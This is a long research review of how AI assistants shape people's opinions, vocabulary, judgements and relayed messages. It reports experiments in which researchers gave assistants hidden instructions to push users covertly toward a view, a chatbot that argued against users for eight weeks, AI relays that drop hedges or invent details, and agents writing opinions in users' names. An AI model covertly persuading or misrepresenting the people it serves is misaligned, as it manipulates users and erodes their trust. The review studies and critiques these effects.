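The researchers in all these experiments built in the bias on purpose. Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong one to see what such a tool could do, and they expected most products to express weaker and less consistent opinions. They had trouble setting up the assistant because, without repeated hidden instructions, its suggestions tended to follow writers who argued strongly for the other side. An ordinary assistant that does the same would mostly give people with firm views more of what they already think.

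That could entrench opinions instead of shifting them, although *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* gives some reason to doubt it. Researchers instructed an AI to strengthen or weaken people's political views through conversation. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, but there was no sign that they could increase it.

People with no firm view are more exposed to a model's bias because their writing gives it little to follow, so any leaning it has will show in its suggestions. Williams-Ceci points to separate studies in which language models produced politically biased text. A company or government could also bias an assistant deliberately with a hidden instruction, as the researchers did to GPT-3 with only a sentence or two. The experiments are therefore good evidence of what a biased assistant can do, but much weaker evidence of what Gmail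 does now.

The exposure was also brief. Participants in the 2023 study spent about six minutes on the whole task, and both teams measured attitudes in the same sitting. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shifts they caused were probably temporary and no larger than those ordinarily caused by advertising. They also argued that a single session might understate the influence of a tool that people use every day. Both could be true, since each shift might fade within hours while daily use keeps renewing it.

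### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested longer exposure, though with a chatbot instead of a writing assistant. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second had an unmodified chatbot. The third had an unmodified chatbot and then a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

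Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single openly persuasive conversation. On a two-option question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone to sit through an openly persuasive conversation.

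The field experiment's result agrees with *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), which argued a week earlier that although AI out-persuades expert humans in studies, there is no sign of such persuasion at work in the world. On its own, that absence is weak evidence about covert influence, because people don't report influence they don't notice. The field experiment is much better evidence because the researchers knew exactly who had the altered chatbot.

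A shift of 1 percentage point is small for eight weeks of effort, but it could matter across a large population. Naaman told Science News that changing the minds of 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could be enough to flip an election. A covert chatbot with a 1-point effect would need 2 million users in the state to change 20,000 answers, and a changed answer about an economic policy may not change a vote.

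### Why the results differ so much

A few minutes with a biased writing assistant appears to have changed opinions about six times as much as two months with a biased chatbot. The studies differ in several ways, some of which explain more of this gap than others.

Differences in measurement scale explain very little of the difference between these results. The 2023 experiment and the field experiment both report results in standard deviations, and 0.2 is much larger than 0.034. The 2026 experiments report the shift in points, but answers between 1 and 5 cannot have a standard deviation of more than about two points, so a shift of almost half a point is at least a fifth of a standard deviation and probably a good deal more. The choice of scale does affect the comparison between open and covert persuasion in the field experiment. Open persuasion was about 21 times as effective on the question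 with two answers, but only about ten times as effective in standard deviations.

The topic could matter, because people may care more about an economic policy than about standardised tests. Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people have entrenched views on it. But the open conversation in the same field experiment changed people's views a lot, so those views were not fixed. The 2026 experiments also covered the death penalty, which is hardly an easy subject.

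Neither the covert chatbot nor the biased autocomplete announced its purpose, so secrecy doesn't distinguish the studies. Openness doesn't seem to explain why the single conversation was effective, either. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that offered relevant facts and counterarguments did about as well without an instruction to persuade as with one, and only removing the facts made a large difference. That study covered conspiracy beliefs, and its results may not hold for policy opinions. If they do, the open conversation probably worked because it contained a lot of argument about one subject.

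This suggests dose is the most likely explanation. The covert chatbot argued only when the policy came up, and most people seldom discuss any particular economic policy with a chatbot. Suppose one user in ten raised it, and the covert argument moved those users' opinions by 0.34 standard deviations, nearly as much as the open conversation did. The average over all users would then be 0.034, the figure Velez and colleagues report. The average would be the same if every user raised the policy often but their opinions hardly moved.

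If the first possibility is true, covert argument is powerful but opportunities for it are rare, and an assistant that brought up politics more often would be more dangerous. If the second is true, covert argument is weak. The average is the right number for estimating how such a chatbot would affect a population that uses it as people use chatbots now. It is much less informative about the effect of each encounter, which the autocomplete experiments measured, since every participant was certain to have one.

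Delay may also contribute. Participants in the writing experiments gave their opinions within minutes, while the effect of an argument from the first week of the field experiment had nearly two months to fade by the end. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* did find a loss of confidence that lasted for up to 21 days, but that loss followed whole conversations about politics, which probably have a more lasting effect than a remark in an answer about something else. Neither team studying autocomplete followed participants long enough to tell whether its influence lasts.

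The remaining difference, between writing and reading, matters most for the claim that people adopt an assistant's views as their own. In the open conversation, people's opinions moved by a third of a standard deviation without their writing an essay for the other side, so a large shift doesn't require self-persuasion. Self-persuasion might still explain how a covert influence has a sizeable effect in a few minutes, since a writer has to respond to each suggestion while a chatbot's user can ignore a sentence. No experiment has yet compared writing and reading with the same topic, arguments and delay.

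Two studies would help. One would give people a biased or a neutral word processor for eight weeks, record how many suggestions on the topic each person saw, and ask for their opinions immediately afterwards and again a month later. It should let them choose what to write about, because people who decide to write about the death penalty probably have firmer views on it than people who are paid to. The other would pair each writer with someone who watches a recording of the essay being written, including the suggestions as they appeared. If the watchers' opinions moved as far as the writers', reading the suggestions would be enough to explain the shift.

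## People who repeat what an AI told them

Someone writing with autocomplete can reject every suggestion. In *A truly human interface*, Corti and Gillespie (2015) studied what happens when a speaker gives up that choice. In experiments at the London School of Economics, a woman sat and talked with a stranger for ten minutes while a chatbot chose nearly every word she said. They called this combination of a human speaker and a computer program an echoborg.

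The method relies on speech shadowing, or repeating someone's words while still listening to them. A hidden microphone carried the stranger's words to a researcher next door, who typed them into the chatbot and read its answer into a radio transmitter. The woman heard the answer through a flesh-coloured earpiece and repeated it. She took about five seconds on average to reply, a long pause in a conversation.

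Stanley Milgram, the psychologist known for his experiments on obedience, began experimenting with the same arrangement in 1981, with a person rather than an AI choosing the words. He called his speakers cyranoids, after the play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which a poet tells a handsome but inarticulate nobleman what to say to a woman. In one study, Milgram supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and the teachers accepted the interviews as genuine. According to the history *Voices off*, apparently none of the people who talked to a cyranoid in his experiments realized that someone else was supplying the words.

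### What the conversation partners noticed

In the echoborg study closest to everyday life, 41 people expected to chat with another participant. Twenty spoke to a woman who repeated a chatbot's replies, and 21 read the chatbot's replies on a screen. Afterwards, 14 of those who used the screen said they had been talking to a computer. Only 3 of those who met the woman said so, but 15 of the 20 suspected that she was acting or giving scripted answers. Some thought the study was about how people treat someone who is shy or has a disability. The people who met the woman also felt less comfortable than those who used the screen.

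In another study, Corti and Gillespie told participants that their partner was either passing on a chatbot's words or only pretending to. Of the 28 participants who spoke face to face, 22 thought their partner was pretending, compared with 11 of the 30 who read the replies on a screen. People seem to assume that whoever says something also thought of it. This assumption has limits, though. When participants knew that two speakers were both relaying words from other sources, 18 of 20 correctly identified which one was speaking for the chatbot.

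These results are now mostly of historical interest. The main program, Cleverbot, replied with lines from its earlier online conversations and often lost track of the discussion, so people were mainly noticing a bad chatbot. The teachers in Milgram's experiment noticed nothing when a fluent adult chose the words, and a current language model is much closer in fluency to that adult than to Cleverbot. If the experiment were repeated today, far fewer people would probably become suspicious. Neither set of experiments shows that people repeat a machine's words of their own accord, since the speakers had agreed to do it.

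### A speech with the chatbot's remark left in

In a speech that spread online in July 2026, Bill Oliver, a Progressive Conservative member of the legislature of New Brunswick, Canada, argued that people come to expect more of advocacy offices than those offices have the power to do. He then read out, "Here's a more natural, flowing version of that section", and carried on (Beschizza, 2026, *Canadian politician mindlessly reads AI-generated speech, prompt and all*). *Kanadischer Politiker liest KI-Chatbot-Antwort vor* (Tageblatt, 2026) reports that nobody, including Oliver, noticed at the time, and that the mistake came to light online only weeks later. Oliver has confirmed that he prepared the speech with AI, according to *MLA under scrutiny after reading AI-written speech in New Brunswick Legislature* (CBC, 2026).

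The stray sentence reads like a chatbot's introduction to its answer, though news reports called it a prompt. It contrasts the new version with "a series of short points", which suggests that the chatbot was rewriting something. Oliver may have written those points himself and asked only for better prose, or they may have come from an earlier answer by the chatbot. The recording is good evidence that he spoke an AI's words without paying attention to them, but it doesn't indicate where he got his opinion of advocacy offices.

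Oliver is unlikely to be the only legislator who uses AI this way. In *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) trained a program to distinguish parliamentary texts written before 2021 from versions that language models had generated from summaries of those texts. They ran it on later texts and found a steady increase in undisclosed AI use from 2022 onwards in both the British and Swedish parliaments. They chose written statements and motions over speeches, partly because transcripts contain traces of spontaneous talk. The finding therefore applies to texts that politicians submit under their names, which their aides may have written, and is little evidence of what politicians would say if interrupted with a question.

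### "Delve" in unscripted conversation

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing of what people have absorbed from chatbots, because they can't paste an answer into a live conversation. Researchers have mostly looked for single words. Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve", "meticulous" and "showcase" much more often than human writers did. These words became more common in scientific writing soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but that may only be because scientists were using it to write.

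Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) found that the same words had also become more common in academic talks on YouTube (*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*). However, academics often speak from notes, which ChatGPT could have written.

In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared about 11 million words from conversational science and technology podcasts before 2022 with about 11 million from after 2022, taking equal numbers of episodes from each podcast. Of the 20 AI-associated words that occurred, 14 became more common and 6 less common. The combined frequency of the 20 words rose by roughly 23 percent. To check whether speech had simply become more formal, they also counted synonyms, such as "explore" and "examine" for "delve", and found no clear overall change.

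The counts for individual words are small. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, but only from about 32 occurrences to about 50, which could be chance. "Align" rose by more than a third, but guests on technology podcasts now have a new reason to say it, since "alignment" is a field of AI research. The mix of speakers also changed. Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21 percent of the words in the earlier period and 31 percent in the later one, because its episodes had grown longer. Any word that Fridman and his guests favour would therefore have become more common overall even if nobody had changed how they talk. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the shift.

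Yakura and colleagues have since expanded their study to deal with problems of this kind. It now covers 824,634 podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026, all of which passed a test for spontaneous conversation. To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control. They combined words that ChatGPT does not favour so that, before its release, the combined frequency rose and fell just as that of "delve" did. If the two frequencies diverge after the release, something has affected "delve" but not the other words.

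Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, science and technology podcasts used "delve" 44 percent more than the synthetic control predicted. The gap was about 30 percent in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no increase. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common. The researchers repeated the analysis using various earlier dates as the release date and found no such acceleration, which is evidence against a trend that was already under way.

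Use of "delve" then peaked around the middle of 2024 and by the end of the study had dropped below the predicted level, by 15 percent in science and technology and by 30 percent in business. Some speakers were probably avoiding the word because it had become known as a sign of AI. Newer models also use it less, so people may have encountered it less often, but that alone should only have returned it to its old level. Use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", which attracted less ridicule, remained elevated.

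The podcasts cannot show how any particular speaker picked up a word, because someone who has never used ChatGPT could have learned "delve" from a colleague who has. Yakura and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", assigned at random for each participant. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 15 participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

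People copy an AI's words the same way they copy each other's, and about as strongly. But millions of people talk to the same model at once.

None of this shows that people borrow opinions from AI. Someone can use "delve" when arguing for or against rent control, and "mug" doesn't express a political view. People's opinions could also be influenced without their borrowing any words, because they can develop an assistant's idea in their own language, as the writers in Bhat and colleagues' study did. A better test would repeat the picture game with politically loaded words. A chatbot could use either "estate tax" or "death tax" while helping someone with an unrelated task, and the researchers could later ask what that person thinks of the tax.

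### Judging faces with a biased AI

A judgement is closer to an opinion than a word is. When a judgement has a correct answer, researchers can also test whether an AI has made people worse at finding it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the groups were more sad, but the first 50 participants answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time.

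The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on those participants' answers, and its answer was "more sad" 65 percent of the time. It had exaggerated their bias because their answers were inconsistent. When a program cannot predict individual answers well, it can still be slightly more accurate by guessing the more common one. In an extreme test, Glickman and Sharot trained the network on random answers with the same slight bias, and its answer was "more sad" every time.

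Another 50 people judged 300 groups of faces with this AI. They gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could then change theirs. They changed their answer on 33 percent of trials when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed. People working alone changed their answers only about 4 percent of the time.

The new participants deferred to the AI more than its accuracy justified. It was right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the first group of participants. If the new participants were as accurate as the first group and their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, the AI was right only about 53 percent of the time when they disagreed with it. In that case, unless they could tell which of its answers to trust, nearly half of their switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

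To find out why people deferred, Glickman and Sharot varied both where the answers came from and where participants believed they came from.

| Actual source of the answers | What participants believed | Switched after a disagreement | "More sad" answers in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 33% | 61% |
| AI | Another person | 17% | 55% |
| People | AI | 32% | 55% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No increase (51% on average) |

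People switched almost three times as often when they thought another person's answers came from an AI. The label made less difference to the last column, which records the answers participants gave before they saw anyone else's. With the AI, the share in that column rose from 50 percent before the interaction to 61 percent in the last block. Participants had learned to see more sadness, since they could not have been copying individual answers they had not yet seen.

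This may have been reasonable, because the researchers had introduced the AI as an algorithm trained for the task. Someone who believed that and saw it answer "more sad" two times out of three might conclude that most of the groups were sad. Accurate AI can also improve people's own judgments. In another experiment, participants estimated what share of a cloud of moving dots was travelling to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the share by 25 points pushed their estimates up by about 2 points. In relative terms the two influenced people equally, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

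Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, an image generator in public use. When they asked it for photographs of financial managers, 85 percent of the results showed white men. Participants were asked to pick which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32 percent of the time before seeing the generated pictures and 38 percent of the time after seeing them briefly. A comparison group that looked at abstract patterns instead showed no increase.

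It is not clear how long any of these effects last. Glickman and Sharot didn't test this, but there is some reason to expect the bias about faces to fade. The first participants began with a stronger lean towards "more sad", at 57 percent, and largely lost it with practice. People who learned the same lean from an AI might lose it too once they worked alone. The task also gave people little basis for keeping their own answer over the AI's, because they had only half a second to look at 12 faces. A doctor who disagrees with an AI about a patient usually has several reasons and would probably switch less often.

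### Words, judgements and opinions

There is strong evidence that people repeat an AI's words. The picture game shows that talking to a chatbot is enough to cause this, and the podcasts suggest that it has happened on a large scale outside the laboratory. The decline of "delve" suggests that people can stop once they notice.

There is good but narrow evidence that AI changes people's judgements. People switched their answers far more often after the AI disagreed with them than after it agreed or when they worked alone, so the AI almost certainly changed their answers. But most of the experiments used quick, difficult perceptual tasks in a single sitting, so we can't infer from them how often people accept wrong answers about their health or taxes.

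The evidence is weakest for opinions. Biased writing assistants can shift the opinions people report in a survey, but this doesn't show that people repeat those opinions to friends. The podcast study is the only one of these with recordings of people talking to each other, and the words it tracked don't express opinions. To study the spread of opinions directly, researchers could have one person ask a chatbot that leans for or against rent control about the subject, then discuss it with someone who has not used the chatbot. A recording would show which of the chatbot's arguments came up and whether the speaker said where they came from. Asking the listener's opinion before and after the conversation would show whether the chatbot had influenced them indirectly.

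## What is lost when AI passes on people's words

AI assistants pass on people's words as well as writing for them. An assistant that shortens an email or tells someone what a friend wants has to choose what to keep, and the recipient usually sees only the result.

Psychologists have long studied how people relay information with the telephone game, in which each player repeats a message to the next. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, replaced the players with a language model. In the human research they review, stories became simpler, doubts and sources disappeared, and emotional material was more likely to be passed on. Their AI chains also simplified texts and lost sources, but they weakened emotion. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had already found that distortion builds up when language models translate a text repeatedly. Ghafouri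 and Ferrara used only English and examined which kinds of content are lost.

### A hundred retellings

Ghafouri and Ferrara started each chain with a short text they had written. They gave it to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. At each later step, a fresh copy of the model received only the previous message and the same instruction. After 100 steps, they asked the model to share the information with a human reader. They ran 100 separate chains for each text, so they could distinguish what usually happens from what happened by chance in one chain.

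The researchers used five kinds of text: a news article, claims of varying confidence, a summary of a debate, competing political arguments, and emotional posts. To measure how the texts changed, they counted how many marked details or phrases remained and had another language model rate qualities such as emotional intensity.

### Moderate confidence and muted feeling

To study confidence, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a paragraph about artificial sweeteners and weight, from extremely hedged to absurdly certain. The versions scored between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 assertiveness scale. After 100 steps, they were all close to 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest averages had shrunk from 4.81 points to 0.60.

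One of the most assertive versions called it "an irrefutable fact" that sweeteners dictate weight loss. The relayed version improved on this by describing them as sugar substitutes that people use to help manage their weight. A hedged version, however, became more assertive as it passed along the chain. The original called any connection to weight "merely hypothetical" and mentioned some scattered observations. The relayed version began "Recent research suggests" and explained that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day.

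Relaying everyone's words with the same moderate confidence therefore helps when the source was boasting, but does harm when the source had good reason to be unsure or certain. Someone who reads only the relayed text cannot tell which happened.

Feelings became weaker, but their intensity converged less than confidence did. Five posts announced the same move to a new job in Seattle, each with more excitement than the last. The most intense, which opened with "I'M SHAKING", fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a 7-point scale of emotional intensity. In the version for human readers, the writer was feeling "a mix of high excitement and significant anxiety", which is accurate but sounds clinical. The second most intense post fell from 5.05 to 1.50 and ended below two posts that had started calmer. The gap between the most and least intense posts shrank by about 40 percent, compared with almost 90 percent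 for confidence.

Some feelings also survived better than others. In another set of posts about the move, a rating model still detected anxiety in 96 percent of the anxious posts and anger in 94 percent of the angry ones after 100 steps, but disgust in only 4 percent of the posts that had expressed it. The final instruction, to share the post with a human reader, then cut anxiety to 27 percent and anger to 59 percent. Most of the posts that changed became hopeful.

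This single step changed anxiety and anger more than the hundred steps before it. The rating model had to choose one of five emotions, with no option for "none", so some of the apparent hope may be politeness. But the anxious posts also went from clearly negative to somewhat positive on a separate scale, so the forced choice cannot explain the whole change. Ghafouri and Ferrara suspect that training a model to be helpful makes it present things more positively to people. If so, any assistant that passes messages between two people could have this problem, since the last message always goes to a person.

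### Who said it, and how sure they were

The news article described an imaginary city's plan to spend $4.7 million renovating three libraries. Ghafouri and Ferrara marked 26 details in its 195 words. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 details remained, in a text of about 50 words. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps.

The name of the city survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities also lasted well. The result of the council's vote survived in 30 percent of chains. Quotations, percentages and hedges mostly disappeared early, with half the chains losing them within one to three steps. The final instruction restored nothing because the model that received it was never given the original.

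One relayed version shows why attribution matters. In the original, a councilman who voted against the plan called the timetable unrealistic and warned of overspending, citing an earlier parks project that went 40 percent over budget. In the relayed version, the library project faces a high probability of delays and "potential budget overruns of up to 40%". This version omits the councilman, so his criticism reads as the article's own assessment, and it presents the parks project's overrun as a forecast for the library project.

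Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the loss as compression, in which the model deletes details without replacing them. The falling word count fits that description, but their examples also contain additions. The relayed library article gives January 2024 as the starting date, although the original gave no year. In the calmest post about the Seattle job, the model added a search for housing near a light rail line and changed the writer's last day in the old job to the first day in the new one. Invented details are worse than missing ones in one respect, because readers of a short text can at least guess that it may be incomplete.

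### Arguments that compete for space

An AI that passes on a text with several views also has to divide the space among them. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with two debates, over whether to allow apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and whether to let a controversial speaker appear at a university. Each text gave four arguments of similar length. Two were strong, meaning that they come readily to mind and seem relevant, and two were weaker but valid. For example, affordability was a strong argument for allowing apartments, and lower carbon emissions was a weaker one.

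The researchers listed eight key phrases for each argument and counted how many remained. When the four arguments were passed on together, the strong ones kept 25 percent of their phrases and the weaker ones 14 percent. When each argument was passed on alone, strong and weaker arguments kept about the same share. The emissions argument kept 34 percent of its phrases alone and 14 percent alongside the others, while the campus safety argument kept 28 or 29 percent either way.

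The strong arguments reliably did better in competition, but even they lost three quarters of their phrases. Competition seemed to hurt the weaker arguments more, but with only eight arguments in total, this could be due to chance. There was no consistent political slant, since arguments for and against each proposal survived equally well overall. The relay favoured considerations people already think of, so unusual objections were more likely to be lost.

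When AI relays a debate, it can also drop the people who hold each view. A text about personal data presented three perspectives and said that every approach has drawbacks. After 100 steps, the chains kept an average of 0.91 of the three perspectives, and 59 percent of the texts still acknowledged a trade-off. The researchers counted a perspective only if enough of its keywords appeared, so they may have missed some paraphrases. The relayed texts increasingly replaced views that some people hold with frameworks and numbered lists. One presented the disagreement as "three primary trade-offs" to navigate. That version mentions no one who wants a particular outcome, which makes it hard to see who would be unhappy with a given choice.

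### What readers made of the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara recruited about 200 people for each kind of text. Each participant read either the original or one relayed version and answered questions about it. The ratings below use a 1-to-7 scale.

| Text | Measure | Original | Relayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | Correct answers to four factual questions | 81% | 42% |
| Hedged text on sweeteners | Author is credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
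| Assertive text on sweeteners | Author is credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Debate about personal data | Presents several perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Debate about a campus speaker | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |
| Calm post about a new job | Feels genuine | 5.25 | 3.72 |
| Intense post about a new job | Feels genuine | 6.02 | 4.74 |

The rise in credibility is the most worrying result, but it comes only from the two texts on sweeteners. Both originals were deliberately strange. One called sweeteners "vague alternatives" to sugar and the other claimed certainty "beyond question", so it is not surprising that readers preferred versions that sounded normal. The experiment did not test whether relaying also makes a sensible, well-written text more credible. Still, the relayed version of the hedged text cited research that the original never mentioned, and readers found it more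 credible and were more willing to share it.

Recall fell more because the relayed article left out facts than because readers forgot them. Two of the four questions asked about missing facts, namely how many jobs the project would create and who had called the timetable unrealistic. Only 1 or 2 percent of the article's readers got those questions right. They did well on the two facts that remained, with 78 and 88 percent correct. The timetable question offered three names, and the relayed article mentioned only one of them, the mayor, so some readers may have credited her with the councilman's objection.

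Readers noticed some of what was missing. They felt less well informed by the relayed library article and understood the data debate less well. After reading the relayed campus debate, they were less confident in their own position, although their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. The relayed version named all four considerations as "pillars" and mentioned balancing them, but gave none of the reasons for them, so the readers' loss of confidence seems appropriate.

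The lower ratings for the emotional posts are harder to interpret because the originals were in the first person, while the relayed versions reported on "the user" in the third person. Readers would probably find a third-person report a less genuine expression of feeling, even if it left nothing out.

### From a hundred steps to two

An exchange between two people who each have an assistant usually involves two rewrites, too few for most of the changes seen in these chains. But half the chains lost the library article's hedges at the first step, and anxious and angry posts also became more positive after only one. Ana's "not sure" about sharing a flat is the kind of phrase that disappears first. The estimate of how quickly hedges disappear is rough, though, because the article contained only two.

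Other research confirms that a single rewrite can change a text's tone and position. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares human and AI edits of the same essays. People made small changes in various directions, while language models made larger ones that moved the essays in the same direction. Essays by people who relied heavily on AI to write also shifted from taking a side to staying neutral. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal stories, AI rewrites used contractions and the first person less often. Asking the model to preserve the writer's voice kept the focus on events, but the rewrites still had fewer words like "because" that explain why things happened.

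The instruction matters at least as much as the number of steps. Ghafouri and Ferrara told the model to share "the important parts", which allows it to leave things out, but Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, asked for the complete message. Each message contained twelve facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. After six steps, a strong model had kept at least 97.3 percent of the facts in every format tested. In plain prose, with an added instruction to convey every fact precisely, it kept all of them. A much smaller model kept 61 to 82 percent.

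A good model can therefore preserve facts through many steps when it is clear that all of them matter. But the facts in Zeng's experiment were mostly names, numbers and requirements, and did not include doubts or feelings. A model that relays text faithfully also passes on any mistakes in it. When Zeng put a wrong name into the small model's chains, the name was still there three steps later in 83 to 100 percent of them, depending on the format.

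Real assistants get both kinds of instruction. Someone who asks for a summary of forty emails wants only the important parts. The sender's assistant more often has to turn a short note into a polite message, which makes the text longer and gives the model room to add things. The chains did not test this kind of expansion. They also ran in only one direction, whereas a confused recipient can write back and ask for clarification.

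The recipient's assistant also has the disadvantage of summarising a text that another assistant has already reworked. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much information is lost this way, using AI agents that learned the hidden rules of small text-based games. Each agent played once and left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as a single agent with a full memory learned in four. Liu then let each writer consult the complete record of earlier games, with the same limit on note length. In the games where the chain had lost most, this recovered 70 to 82 percent of the loss, so writing summaries from other summaries caused more of the loss in those games than the length limit did.

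Learning a game is different from conveying an opinion, but the same remedy could work for opinions too. The recipient's assistant would lose less if it could read what the sender originally typed. But senders often tell their own assistant things they would not want the recipient to know.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system that combines people's views and lets them respond to the result. It tries to write a statement that a divided group can endorse, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They built it at Google DeepMind from a language model that is now several generations old, and named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

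The groups typically had five members, who never spoke to each other directly. For each question, the procedure took about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately wrote a short paragraph with an opinion and reasons.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second predicted how each member would rank them, and the system chose among them by counting those predictions as votes.
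3. The members ranked the statements they received, and a count of their real votes picked a winner.
4. Each member privately wrote a critique of the winning statement.
5. The system wrote new statements using the critiques, the first winner and the original opinions. The members ranked these too, and then chose between the first winner and the revised one.

In one experiment, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a participant who had received brief training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the AI's statement 56 percent of the time. The AI's statements were somewhat longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. This is a moderate advantage over amateurs, and we can't tell from it how the system would do against a professional.

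Across three sets of participants, 64 to 68 percent of choices favoured the statement revised using critiques over the first one. People might prefer a statement simply because they had worked on it, so Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the system received them only in some cases. Participants ranked the revised statements higher when the system had received the critiques.

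Groups were also less divided after using the system, but not after members only read each other's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the difference between the shares of members who agreed and disagreed with a position, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60. The result held in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and that the revised ones gave the minority more than its share. At the same time, support for the majority's position grew. A member of the minority could therefore see their objection in the final statement while some people who had shared it changed their minds.

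Plain summaries seem to represent minorities less well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), several language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. Every model represented people less well if they considered their own view a minority one. This matters for proposals to use systems like the Habermas Machine with very large groups, because participants could not read every opinion to see what was missing.

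### Is agreement the right goal?

Critics of the Habermas Machine have objected more to its purpose than to its performance. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises three papers from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas never treated consensus as the goal of deliberation, so a system that maximises agreement may work against the free exchange he had in mind. Palomo Hernández points out that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what deliberation should achieve. Oleart and Palomo Hernández warn more broadly that technical fixes can make political conflicts look like engineering problems. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships that democratic participation depends on.

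Evidence from a later system gives the first objection some support. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) compared ten ways of producing a group statement and had other language models rate the results. The most representative method scored about 2 out of 5 for being specific enough to act on. The most specific method scored 3 to 4, but the models' ratings differed on how well it represented people. Low and colleagues explain that a statement has to stay close to what everyone already shares, which tends to make its language generic. A group that needs a decision may be better off with a clear account of its disagreement.

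Tessler and colleagues concede in their 2026 paper that participants cannot easily see how a language model gets from their opinions to a statement. They suggest building fairness rules into the system, for example by changing how it counts votes, and monitoring whether it follows them. That would help to show that the count was fair, but a fair count of badly predicted preferences would still misrepresent people. In the experiments, participants' real rankings gave some protection against this.

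### When people can check but rarely do

People whose words entered Ghafouri and Ferrara's chains could not object to what came out. Members of a Habermas Machine group ranked the statements and criticised the first winner before the system revised it. The system also went back to their original opinions when it revised, a practice that prevented most of the loss in Liu's games. The chain and Habermas Machine experiments measured different things, so they cannot show how much of the difference between their results is due to checking. People may also endorse a statement that differs from what they first said. But the experiment that hid some critiques from the system is direct evidence that corrections improve the result.

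Habermolt, a public website built by Low and colleagues, shows that giving people a chance to check what AI agents write for them is not enough. Each user's agent interviews them and keeps notes on their views. It then joins debates on a schedule, usually without the user, writes an opinion in the user's name and ranks proposed group statements. Users can edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and they get a weekly email identifying the contribution most likely to misrepresent them.

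Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site ever revised one. Some of the others were probably satisfied, but the opinions seem to have needed checking. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote on their own began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical texts. The average was 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview about the specific topic, though there were only 33 of these. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive, and Low and colleagues suspect that the model's default view was influencing them.

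*DOCKET* (2026) suggests what such a default might be in one setting, public comments on proposed US regulations. In comments by language models, 60 percent of the claims were about procedure, compared with 16 percent in comments by people. Claims based on experience made up 0.8 percent of the models' total. Regulators already have lawyers to advise on procedure, and they ask for comments partly to hear from people a rule would affect.

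When Habermolt's users did correct their agents, the corrections mostly changed the agents' notes, which affected future debates. Similar opinions the agent had already submitted stayed the same unless the user found and fixed each one, so the more an agent had done for someone, the more work this would be. The Habermas Machine's participants could not put off the checking, because ranking and criticising statements was the task they had signed up for. It took much of the 15 minutes they spent on each question, and most people who delegate a message do so to save that kind of time.

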